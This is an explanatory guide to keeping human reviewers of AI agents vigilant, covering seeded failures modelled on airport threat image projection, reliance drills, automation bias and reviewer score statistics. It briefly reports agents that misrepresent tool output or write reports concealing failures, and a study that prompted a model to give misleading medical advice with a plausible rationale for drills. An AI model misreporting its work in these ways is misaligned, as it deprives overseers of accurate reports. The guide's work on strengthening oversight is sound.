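# Seeded failures and reviewer rotation: keeping human oversight of AI capable over time

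## Why reviewers who rarely see an error stop finding them

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces or proposes to do, with the power to correct or stop it. Much of this work now concerns AI agents, which use a language model to plan a task, act through software tools, look at the outcome and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software around the model can include approval checkpoints, where the agent waits for consent from a person, called a reviewer. Organisations have three main ways to find out whether reviewers still catch errors after months of seeing few. They can plant known errors in the work (seeded failures), rotate who reviews what and for how long, and watch decision times and consistency for signs of lapsed attention.

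Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent to handle small claims. The agent reads each file, drafts a payment and asks a reviewer to approve or reject it. The reviewer makes about 200 of these decisions a day, or 1,000 a week. Suppose 20 of those payments are wrong because they are duplicates, the policy has lapsed or the bank account does not belong to the claimant. Capable oversight means that the reviewer notices the error, judges it correctly and can still stop the payment. A reviewer who spots an odd account number but takes it for a formatting quirk has failed, as has one who understands the problem an hour after the money has left.

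Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that under the EU AI Act, overseers are expected to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, and intervene or override. They add that governance frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do this at each decision.

At least four things weaken a reviewer's ability to find errors. Errors may be so rare that the reviewer stops expecting them (the prevalence effect). The reviewer's attention may decline over hours of work (the vigilance decrement). The reviewer may defer to the machine (automation bias), or may slowly forget how to do the underlying work. All four lead reviewers to approve items they should reject, but the remedies differ. For example, a break helps a reviewer who is tired, but not one who has forgotten how to read an insurance policy.

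### Rare errors

Radiologists worried early on that rare disease might be easier to miss. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner were the first visual cognition researchers to test this, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for a target in cluttered pictures, somewhat like baggage X-rays, and the experimenters varied how often a target was present. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The proposed explanation was that each correct "nothing here" made people give up a little sooner, until they were searching for less time than it takes, on average, to find a target.

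Experts at work show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workflow of an urban hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that the overall cancer rate barely changed. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in that session. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes other studies that found the effect with driving hazards and skin lesions.

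The frequency of each kind of error matters as well as the overall error rate. In the game Airport Scanner, players look for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appear less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, which explained about 92% of the variation in detection. Missing an item in a game has few consequences, so the exact figures may not carry over to paid work. Still, an insurance reviewer who sees duplicates every week and a forged policy once a year is probably more likely to miss the forgery.

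The effect has limits. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, in a task that was fairly easy overall. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) challenges the effect more directly. Twenty adults each searched 1,400 displays for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of the participants could press a key to take back their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of tools when half the displays held one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when one in fifty did. Those with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%. People had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit.

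This suggests giving an approval queue an undo button and a short delay before the agent acts. Both are easy to add, but they probably won't be enough. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. The two researchers doubted that either hasty key presses or rarity explained radiologists' misses. Evans and colleagues then found that rarity did matter for radiologists, so hasty responses cannot be the only reason people miss rare targets.

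### Missing more without losing ability

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of faulty items they reject, and their false alarm rate is the share of sound items they reject. Psychologists interpret the two rates with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between a person's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones and their readiness to call an item faulty.

The theory supposes that every item leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty items arouse more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects. If both ranges follow normal curves of equal width, then

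d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A c of zero is neutral, and a higher c means that the reviewer needs more suspicion before rejecting anything. Here are three invented weeks at the insurance company, each with 1,000 payments, 20 of them faulty.

| Reviewer | Faulty: rejected / approved | Sound: rejected / approved | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
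|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 16 / 4 | 48 / 932 | 80% | 4.9% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Same ability, readier to approve | 10 / 10 | 6 / 974 | 50% | 0.6% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Reduced ability | 10 / 10 | 48 / 932 | 50% | 4.9% | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The reviewer who has become readier to approve can tell good payments from bad exactly as well as the attentive one, but lets through ten bad payments instead of four. This reviewer also looks better to a manager, because correct decisions rise from 948 to 984 out of 1,000 and the share of rejections that are justified rises from one in four to ten in sixteen. All the harm comes from the missed errors, which the company cannot count unless it planted them or checks the approvals again.

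Distinguishing a reviewer who is readier to approve from one whose ability has fallen also requires the false alarm rate, because both have the same hit rate of one half.

Low prevalence seems mainly to make people readier to say that nothing is wrong. It typically lowers hits and false alarms together, as Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. This pattern suggests that people apply a stricter criterion for reporting a target and stop searching sooner. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* plots the same pattern for radiologists and novices. The shift is somewhat reasonable, because most suspicions are wrong when errors are rare, but it is harmful when missing an error is much worse than taking a needless second look. One remedy, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised both detection and false alarms, according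 to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, as one would expect if the criterion had simply moved back.

### Hours on watch

In 1948 Norman Mackworth reported experiments in which people watched a clock-like device whose hand advanced in single steps. They had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps. After half an hour, they were clearly detecting fewer jumps. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, recounts that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a company that responds to a missed error by reminding reviewers to take care may not improve detection.

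Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why people detect fewer signals the longer they watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from everything else. Swets reviewed the evidence in 1977 and concluded that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the fall in detections, and that sensitivity dropped by about 20% in the studies where it dropped at all. Parasuraman (1979) concluded that sensitivity fell only in tasks where items came fast and the watcher had to compare each with a remembered standard, but See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions and found losses in a much wider range of tasks. *The vigilance decrement* also raises the simpler possibility that people stop looking for stretches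 of time, which lowers hits and false alarms alike and is hard to distinguish statistically from the other two explanations.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to an approval queue. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* stresses that the clock hand's double step is gone in a moment, whereas a screening image stays up until the reader moves on. A payment request also stays up, so time-on-task studies of airport screeners are probably a better guide to queue work than Mackworth's clock task. Watching a live stream of an agent's actions is closer to Mackworth's task.

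### Deferring to the machine

The insurance reviewer sees each claim only after the agent has drafted a payment and attached a fluent explanation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A related bias, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before making their own.

The evidence that Mitchell and colleagues collect suggests how this happens. Chatbot users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced software developers who supervised coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct once it had passed its automated tests. These shortcuts are sensible most of the time, but they fail in exactly the cases a reviewer is there to catch, and even a rested reviewer can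 take them. More explanation from the agent doesn't reliably solve this, because an explanation can itself be wrong and can also anchor the reviewer's judgment.

### Forgetting the work

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, is the classic account of skill loss. Automation leaves the operator two jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and both depend on abilities the operator no longer exercises. Physical skills, particularly timing, fade without use. Knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and it becomes harder to recall when a person seldom needs it. An operator who takes over is also likely to face an abnormal situation, which calls for more skill than usual.

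Bainbridge pointed out that former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the time, so the plants depended on skills that later generations of operators would never acquire. An insurer whose reviewers all once assessed claims by hand is in the same position.

Monitoring is also difficult when engineers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator. The operator then has no independent standard for checking its decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. The systems that fail least may need the most spending on training, because daily work gives operators so little practice. The paper is an argument from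 the human-factors research of its day and contains no experiment of its own, but later writers on AI have continued to cite it.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an AI agent erodes the abilities that supervision needs. Users have to grant permissions, check accuracy and foresee side effects while pursuing their own goals. The agent also produces long, technical material faster than anyone can read it. Users end up approving prompt after prompt and stop looking closely, a state known as approval fatigue. They also practise the underlying work less, so their judgement weakens even when they do look.

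They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on users' approval. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next reviewer's job harder.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the idea that the harm is modest and will pass as people adapt to agents the way they adapted to search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, often as part of a plan already under way. They cite a growing number of people who report trouble keeping their attention on such work, and a brain-recording study that found reduced connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch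 up, and that some improvements in reasoning make agents more prone to invent or misreport the results of their tools.

The evidence is uneven. Self-reports show that the work is unpleasant but don't show that detection has fallen, and essay writing differs greatly from approving payments. The contrast with search engines is more persuasive, and the prevalence experiments strengthen it. Fleck and Mitroff say their volunteers adapted to rare targets by responding faster. People adjust to the error rate they experience. Someone who clicks on a bad search result usually finds out within seconds, but a reviewer who approves a bad payment may never hear of it, so reviewers come to believe that approving is safe, and more strongly as agents improve. There is still little direct measurement of people checking AI, although researchers have begun to supply it, in one experiment with 1,053 testers.

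### Which practice suits which cause

Seeded failures bear most directly on the prevalence effect. They let the organisation count misses it could not otherwise count, and they may also make errors feel less rare if there are enough of them and reviewers get feedback. Bainbridge warned against a version of this idea in which a computer's failure rate is artificially raised to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. An organisation that plants errors must therefore consider what reviewers will conclude about the agent.

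Breaks and rotation within a shift address the vigilance decrement. Skill loss develops over months and calls for slower rotation between AI-assisted work and the same work done unaided.

Rotation does little to reduce automation bias, since the new reviewer reads the same fluent explanation. A seeded failure can measure the bias if the planted error comes with a persuasive rationale. Mitchell and colleagues suggest reducing it by having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.

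Decision times and override rates (the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers reject or change) can warn that reviewers are missing errors, but tracking them doesn't fix the problem. If reviews get shorter while approvals hold steady, reviewers may be paying less attention. A falling override rate is equally consistent with a reviewer who has stopped judging and an agent that has improved. Distinguishing the two requires seeded failures or a second person's re-check.

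## Designing the seeded failures

Mitchell and colleagues call seeded failures "canaries." Airports have planted fake bombs in baggage screeners' work since the 1990s, and the airports' method is a good template for AI review.

### How airports do it

Threat image projection, or TIP, merges pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of data from a European airport, where TIP worked like this:

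1. For each type of X-ray machine, the airport kept a library of about 1,000 recorded threat images. Some 600 showed homemade bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Each object appeared in four images, taken from different angles. Staff replaced at least 10% of the images each year.
2. A screener logged in with a personal ID, usually for a turn of about 20 minutes.
3. The software added a randomly chosen threat to 2.9% of bag images. Airports generally use a rate between 1% and 4%.
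4. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button, and the system immediately reported whether it had planted one.
5. If it had, the screener examined the bag again without the fake, since the bag itself still needed checking. If it hadn't, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosive.
6. The system recorded a hit or a miss under the screener's ID.

A screener who doesn't respond within a set time gets a message reporting the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

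*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which the UK has kept in its own law, also requires that screeners get no hint that a fake is coming or on the screen until the feedback message appears. The message must leave the bag image visible and stay up until the screener clears it. Each system needs a named administrator, restricted access to its settings and at least 12 months of stored results.

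An approval queue can copy most of this. At the insurance company, the software could pick 10 to 40 of a reviewer's 1,000 weekly payments and show an altered draft instead of the agent's original. After the reviewer approves or rejects it, the software would explain the test and return the original for a real decision. The main difference is that a bomb is a threat in any bag, while an account number is wrong only in relation to the claimant's file, so it takes more work to plant a convincing payment error and confirm that it is an error.

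Feedback also carries a risk. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing. They recommend continuing covert tests, in which people carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An insurer can reduce the risk by sending every rejected ordinary payment to a second person, so that the payment is investigated rather than quickly approved when the reviewer learns it was not a test.

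### Which failures to plant

Past incidents are the easiest source of seeded failures because they are realistic and the organisation already knows what went wrong. But they show how earlier versions of the agent failed, so a library built only from incidents will miss the errors of a newer model.

Known weaknesses of AI systems fill some of that gap. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that call a tool with the wrong settings, misrepresent a tool's output or write reports that conceal a failure. An insurer could plant a draft stating that the policy check came back "active" when the attached result reads "lapsed". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists laboratory experiments in which researchers planted invented source content in a writing task, wrong predictions accompanied by explanations, and a made-up answer to a question that had no answer.

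Rare, severe errors should make up a larger share of seeded failures than they do of real errors. Bombs almost never turn up at a checkpoint, but they made up about 60% of the European airport's library. An insurer that planted errors in proportion to past mistakes would plant mostly duplicates and very few forged policies. Since people tend to miss the kinds of target they seldom see, practice with duplicates probably does little to help reviewers catch forgeries. Examples within a category should also vary. For a TIP library that Hofer and Schwaninger studied, police experts picked 64 bombs to represent the different types.

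Whatever mix of planted errors the designer chooses, they should write it down and keep it the same between comparisons. A hit rate is an average over the planted errors, so replacing forgeries with duplicates could raise it even if the reviewers haven't changed.

### How hard to make them

A seeded error can't show who is slipping if everyone catches it or nobody does. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, Cormier and Fobes (1996) describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration would test TIP on a new explosives scanner. They planned to look for test images that all or none of the screeners judged correctly, and wanted most images to fall in between. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more images, starting with the easiest, as the average hit rate approaches 90%.

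The difficulty of spotting an object in an X-ray image of a bag depends mainly on the object's angle, how much other items cover it and how cluttered the bag is. In an approval queue, the difficulty of spotting a failure probably depends on how many documents the reviewer has to open, how far apart the conflicting facts are and how convincing the agent's explanation is.

Hofer and Schwaninger's library varies difficulty systematically by combining each of the 64 bombs with eight bags, which eight screening experts had rated for difficulty. An insurer could likewise plant a lapsed policy in three versions: one with the expiry date on the main screen, one with the date in an attachment, and one with the date in an attachment while the agent confidently states that the policy is active. If reviewers catch the second version much more often than the third, the agent's claim is probably swaying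 them.

Difficulty can greatly affect how often people find a planted item. In the covert tests that Buser and colleagues analysed, the odds of finding the item were about an eighth as high in the most complex tests as in the simplest. The airport's quality team re-rated each test's complexity after discussing its outcome, so hindsight may have widened that gap. Experts should therefore rate the difficulty of planted errors before any reviewer sees them.

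### Who checks the answer key

The answer key for a seeded failure records what is wrong, where the evidence is and which responses count as a catch. Someone first has to confirm that the original item was sound. Otherwise a reviewer might reject the altered version for a genuine error the designer overlooked, and the system would score the wrong thing.

The key should also require reviewers to give the location of the error or their reason for rejecting the item. If the planted error is a payment to a stranger's account, a reviewer who rejects the payment because the claim form lacks a signature has not caught it. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), screeners had to double-click on the suspected threat before rejecting a bag.

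It also helps to have qualified people do the task without the AI. If they get it wrong too, reviewers who miss the error may lack the knowledge, and more scepticism towards the agent wouldn't help them.

Airports have outside checks as well. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016) lists the libraries approved for UK screening equipment. The European Commission's regulation requires national authorities to check regularly that the images are realistic, relevant and up to date. An insurer could give this job to its internal auditors or to claims specialists from another team, as long as they don't review the same queue.

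### Clean items

Scoring a reviewer also requires the false alarm rate, which is hard to measure, as Hofer and Schwaninger explain for cabin baggage screening. When a screener raises an alarm on a bag with no planted threat, the bag may still hold a real prohibited item, so the alarm may be correct. The reports they studied also left out bags that screeners had rightly cleared. Among 333 screeners, the rate of alarms without a planted threat ranged from 0% to 19%, so some screeners may have caught more planted threats partly by flagging more bags.

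Systems for checked baggage avoid the problem because their screeners often work away from the passengers and never see the real bags, so the system can show them complete recorded images. In Hofer and Schwaninger's library, every bag with a bomb also appeared without one, which let them measure the actual false alarm rate. Cormier and Fobes planned a smaller share of harmless images, 20%.

For AI review, the clean items should include ordinary cases as well as cases that look odd but are correct, such as a payment to a new bank account with proof of the change on file. If all the clean items look odd, the measured false alarm rate will be higher than the rate in daily work. Real payments that a second person has verified are the easiest source, and they need no special handling because nothing in them is false.

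Some clean payments should go through the same insertion process as the errors. If reviewers reject these more often than other clean payments, the process is probably revealing which payments are tests. Cormier and Fobes planned the same check, comparing screeners' judgments of planted harmless images with their judgments of harmless bags that set off the scanner on their own.

### Live queue or practice session

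A synthetic failure exercise is a planned test of reviewers that uses seeded failures, either in live work or in a separate practice session. In a practice session everyone can judge the same items, and a missed error can't hurt anybody. Cormier and Fobes considered such sessions necessary for comparing individuals, because screeners in live work see different images and sometimes decide together with a supervisor. They also warned that threats are unusually common in a practice test. Their test would have put 15 threats in a set of 30 images, and a rate that high can make people more likely to call something a threat.

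The gap between routine work and the test session in Evans and colleagues' study suggests that this warning matters a great deal for reviewers who rarely see an error. A practice session can show that a reviewer can recognise a forged policy, but only the live queue can show whether they notice one during routine work. It makes sense to use live tests by default and to keep practice sessions for dangerous errors and for comparisons between people.

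Airports usually announce the programme but not the individual tests. Screeners at the European airport knew that TIP monitored them, but not which bags it would use. The first feedback message would reveal a secret programme anyway. The timing should be irregular, because a reviewer who expects one test each morning can relax after finding it. Cormier and Fobes planned an average of one planted image per 75 bags, with the gap varying between 50 and 100.

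### The reliance drill

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) adapt the idea to AI advice in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. They call people over-reliant if they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would solve more effectively alone. A reliance drill is a five-step exercise that deliberately worsens the AI's output to see whether people still try to follow it.

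The investigators first decide how to impair the AI. If a task allows no errors, one small mistake is enough impairment. When speed matters too, managers must judge how bad a fast answer has to be before a slower human one is better. If they can't set that threshold in advance, they can plant mistakes of varying severity and see which ones reviewers miss.

The next step is a risk assessment, which weighs realism against possible harm. An unannounced drill during normal work is the most realistic, but the investigators must be confident that they can stop it before anyone gets hurt. Time pressure, open-ended or irreversible decisions and a lack of fail-safes reduce that confidence. In a hospital, a manager could secretly schedule drills away from emergencies, or some doctors could have the power to suspend them. Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills for nuclear command and control and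 for military operators who watch for threats, and would run drills for both only in a dedicated training environment.

The third step is the drill itself. In the fourth, investigators check whether anyone followed the faulty advice and correct any harm that resulted. They also look for staff who have become anxious, switched to unmonitored AI tools or begun to distrust good advice. The final step addresses over-reliance, first with a simple warning, then with training or a redesign of the work if the problem persists.

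Hunter and colleagues suggest producing the errors by instructing the model to mislead. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a question about a breathless patient with an unusual heart sound. The model usually gave the right answer, a hole between the heart's upper chambers. When told to mislead, it named a narrowed heart valve and added a plausible explanation. This method takes little effort, but nobody has checked an error that a model invents on the spot, so the drill has no reliable answer key. It is safer to generate such errors in advance, have an expert check them and store the good ones in a library.

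Hunter and colleagues propose the reliance drill but report no results from using it. Their appendix outlines a trial, which they did not run, in which at least 150 medical students would answer difficult multiple-choice questions. One group would work alone, another would have AI help, and a third would have the same help plus one or two planted errors with feedback. The laboratory studies with planted AI errors show that people can be tested this way, but they do not show that repeated drills keep reviewers alert at work.

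### Making planted errors look real

If reviewers can recognize seeded failures by some telltale sign, their hit rate shows how well they spot fakes rather than real failures. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), an earlier study by Riz à Porta's team, measured how common such signs were. The team asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. In 17% of the images, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In 15%, it lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. At least one of these faults, known as artifacts, appeared in 24% of images, and 26% showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Most of these problems came from loose items in trays. Of the images with a threat among loose items, 65% had an artifact or an unlikely scenario, compared with 8% of those with a threat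 in a bag.

The team's 2025 experiment tested whether the artifacts helped screeners. A new group of 83 screeners searched the same 600 images, mixed with threat-free images. Threats that passed through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because people notice the fault only after they have found the threat. Screeners found misaligned threats about 6.5 percentage points more often. Since roughly one image in six had a misaligned threat, Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that removing the misalignment would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

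Excluding images of uncluttered bags had a larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. Terrorists would presumably choose cluttered bags, so TIP scores probably overstate how often screeners would catch a real bomb. These estimates come from a statistical model of existing images from one airport, not from an experiment that added and removed artifacts.

An insurer should therefore plant errors in long, messy claims as well as in tidy ones. But it shouldn't assume that artifacts in text are as harmless as those in images. A misaligned bomb in an image is a faint clue, but a missing timestamp on every planted payment would let reviewers find all of them without reading the claims.

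The simplest way to find such clues is to ask reviewers what gives the tests away, as Riz à Porta's team did when it interviewed nine screeners before the rating study. Another check is to compare performance on real and invented cases. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image Projection* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a plan to do this with screeners, using real and projected threats. An insurer could do the same in a practice session by mixing genuine past errors with invented ones of similar difficulty. If reviewers did much better on the invented errors, that would suggest those errors are artificially easy.

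Reviewers can also recognize a seeded failure if they have seen it before. Cormier and Fobes planned to show screeners eight images from three weeks earlier mixed with eight new ones, and ask which they had seen before. The European Commission's regulation requires systems that use complete bag images to have a library large enough that a screener is reasonably sure not to see the same image twice within 12 months. Familiarity with the images can also raise hit rates without any gain in skill. Hit rates at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but it wasn't possible to tell from the data whether screeners had become more skilled or had got to know the images.

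### Keeping planted errors contained

In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like an explosive on her screen. She pressed the button that should have told her it was a test, but the system didn't respond, according to AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*. Staff then searched the bags by hand for a device that didn't exist, as Schneier (2006) recounts in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*. Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours. Four years earlier, a screener in Los Angeles mistook a projected image of a gun for a real one. The Los Angeles Times' *LAX Terminals Cleared; Security Test Blamed* reports that officials partly evacuated two terminals and 15 flights left late.

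The disruption happened because both screeners had spotted the planted item. Rejecting a planted error can do damage, just as approving one can. At the insurer, a rejection might freeze a customer's account or start a fraud investigation. When an item is planted, the approve and reject buttons should therefore both lead to the test system. Supervisors also need a separate way to check whether a suspicious item is a test, in case the feedback message fails.

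A second, independent barrier should stop the action itself. If the queue software fails and releases a planted payment, the payment system should still reject it, for example because it is addressed to a blocked test account.

Planted items must also stay out of the organisation's data. If developers use approvals to train the agent, approved plants would teach it that those errors are acceptable. Planted items would also distort the override rate and counts of real errors. Reviewers' scores also need protection. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers can reuse the data for performance evaluation. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. The organisation should decide who may see individual reviewers' scores before it collects any.

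### One planted error from start to finish

Hunter and colleagues illustrate their drill with doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients' emails. They suggest planting an error in perhaps one reply in a thousand, so a doctor who checks 50 a day would see one about once a month. The details below are invented.

A large medical practice creates a fictional patient with a realistic record. She emails to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Her medication list includes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The AI's original draft correctly tells her to avoid ibuprofen. The altered draft says that a few days of ibuprofen will be fine if she takes it with food.

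| Answer key | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planted error | The draft tells a patient on warfarin that she can take ibuprofen |
| Evidence | The medication list, one click away from the draft |
| Difficulty | Medium: her email doesn't mention warfarin |
| Counts as a catch | The doctor removes the ibuprofen advice, or rejects the draft because of the warfarin |
| Doesn't count | The doctor changes the tone, or only adds "call us if you feel unwell" |
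| Checked by | A pharmacist and a doctor from another practice, who both answered the email without AI |

Because the patient is fictional, the test doesn't delay anyone's treatment. The practice disconnects the send button for her record. As a second barrier, her email address and phone number lead to the drill coordinator. She has no pharmacy on file, so a prescription can't go anywhere.

On the day of a drill, the coordinator checks that the practice isn't short of staff or dealing with an emergency, then releases the email at a random time. Any doctor can suspend drills with one click. If nobody has opened the email by evening, the coordinator withdraws it.

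If the doctor presses send, the system blocks the email and immediately shows the planted sentence beside the medication list. The correction can't wait for a monthly report, because a doctor who has just accepted the false advice might repeat it to a real patient that afternoon. A doctor who corrects or rejects the draft also gets a message, so that nobody spends time following up a patient who doesn't exist.

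The coordinator then searches for anything else the doctor did for this patient, such as booking an appointment or leaving a task for a nurse, and cancels it. The coordinator also asks whether the doctor used the draft's advice elsewhere. Next, the coordinator moves the draft, the doctor's edits and the result to a restricted drill log, removes the fictional record from the practice's patient list, and removes its emails from the practice's statistics and any data sent to the AI's developer. As a final check, the coordinator searches all outgoing mail for the planted sentence.

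Other doctors get the same case with the original, correct draft, which shows how often they reject sound advice. Doctors discuss cases with each other, so the practice retires both versions after a few weeks and builds the next case around a different patient and drug.

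## How many seeded failures to use and what a score can show

Suppose the insurance reviewer catches 16 of the first 20 planted payment errors, a hit rate of 80%. That score reflects both skill and luck, since a few unusually well-hidden errors could pull a very good reviewer down to 80%. Anyone acting on the score needs to know its reliability, which is how much scores reflect lasting differences between reviewers rather than chance. They also need to know its validity, which is how well a score on seeded failures predicts the detection of real ones.

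### The margin of error on one score

A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true hit rates that are compatible with an observed one:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed hit rate, n is the number of seeded failures and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. Catching 16 of 20 is compatible with a true hit rate of roughly 58% to 92%, so the insurer can't tell whether the reviewer misses two errors in five or one in twelve. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to 71% to 87%.

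This matters once there is a pass mark. Suppose the insurer retrains anyone who scores below 70%. With 20 tests, a reviewer whose true rate is 80% has a 9% chance of failing, and one whose true rate is 60% has a 25% chance of passing. A team of a dozen reviewers with a true rate of 80% would therefore send about one person to retraining each round through bad luck alone. With 100 tests, the chances of wrongly failing and wrongly passing fall to 0.6% and 2.5%.

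Scores for a single kind of error are even less certain. If six of the planted payments rest on forged policies and the reviewer catches all six, the true miss rate for forgeries could still be as high as 39%. When a reviewer misses none in a larger set of tests, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of tests, so a reviewer who catches 100 out of 100 might still miss 3%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses the same rule to work out how many AI drafts someone must audit before it is safe to stop checking them.

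Detecting a decline takes even more tests, because both the earlier score and the later one are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a reviewer's score has fallen from 80% to 60%, the insurer needs about 80 seeded failures in each period. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 in each period.

A test needs enough clean cases to measure false alarms. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) propose testing reviewers with planted errors and calculate how precise the results would be. In their example, 100 faulty and 100 clean cases give a standard error of about 0.25 for d′, the measure of how well someone tells faulty items from sound ones. When false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases, so raising their number to 400 cuts the standard error to 0.16. In the invented weeks at the insurer, the attentive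 reviewer and the one with reduced ability differed by 0.8 in d′. With 100 cases of each kind per person, that gap is a little over two standard errors of the difference, so the test would usually detect it. With 20 of each, the gap is about one standard error, and the test could easily miss it.

### How many tests it takes to tell reviewers apart

The best evidence on reliability comes from the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, with four years of data on 1,199,838 planted threats and 728 screeners. For each half-year, they paired each screener's consecutive tests, randomly split each pair between two groups, and checked whether the screeners who scored well on one group of tests also scored well on the other. They did this for 10,000 random splits.

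The correlation between the groups estimates the reliability of the scores. A reliability of 0.7 means 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people, and 30% from chance. During the first five half-years, when the average hit rate was below 90%, each screener needed 93 to 123 tests for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7.

Reliability grows with the number of tests according to the Spearman–Brown formula, which matched the airport's data well:

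new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where r is the present reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. If 100 tests give 0.7, then 200 give 2 × 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82, and 400 give 4 × 0.7 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.90. The formula also works downwards: 20 tests give only about 0.32. The table applies it to an insurance reviewer who meets 20 seeded failures a week.

| Seeded failures | Weeks needed | Reliability | True rates compatible with an 80% score | What the score can support |
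|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.32 | 58–92% | Explaining the missed errors to the reviewer |
| 100 | 5 | 0.70 | 71–87% | Comparing groups, or a first look at one person |
| 200 | 10 | 0.82 | 74–85% | Requiring extra training |
| 400 | 20 | 0.90 | 76–84% | Taking someone off the work |

Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups, such as when an airport tries out new equipment. When a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. It seems reasonable to require 0.8 before assigning a short course, since an unnecessary one does a good reviewer little harm, and 0.9 before removing anyone.

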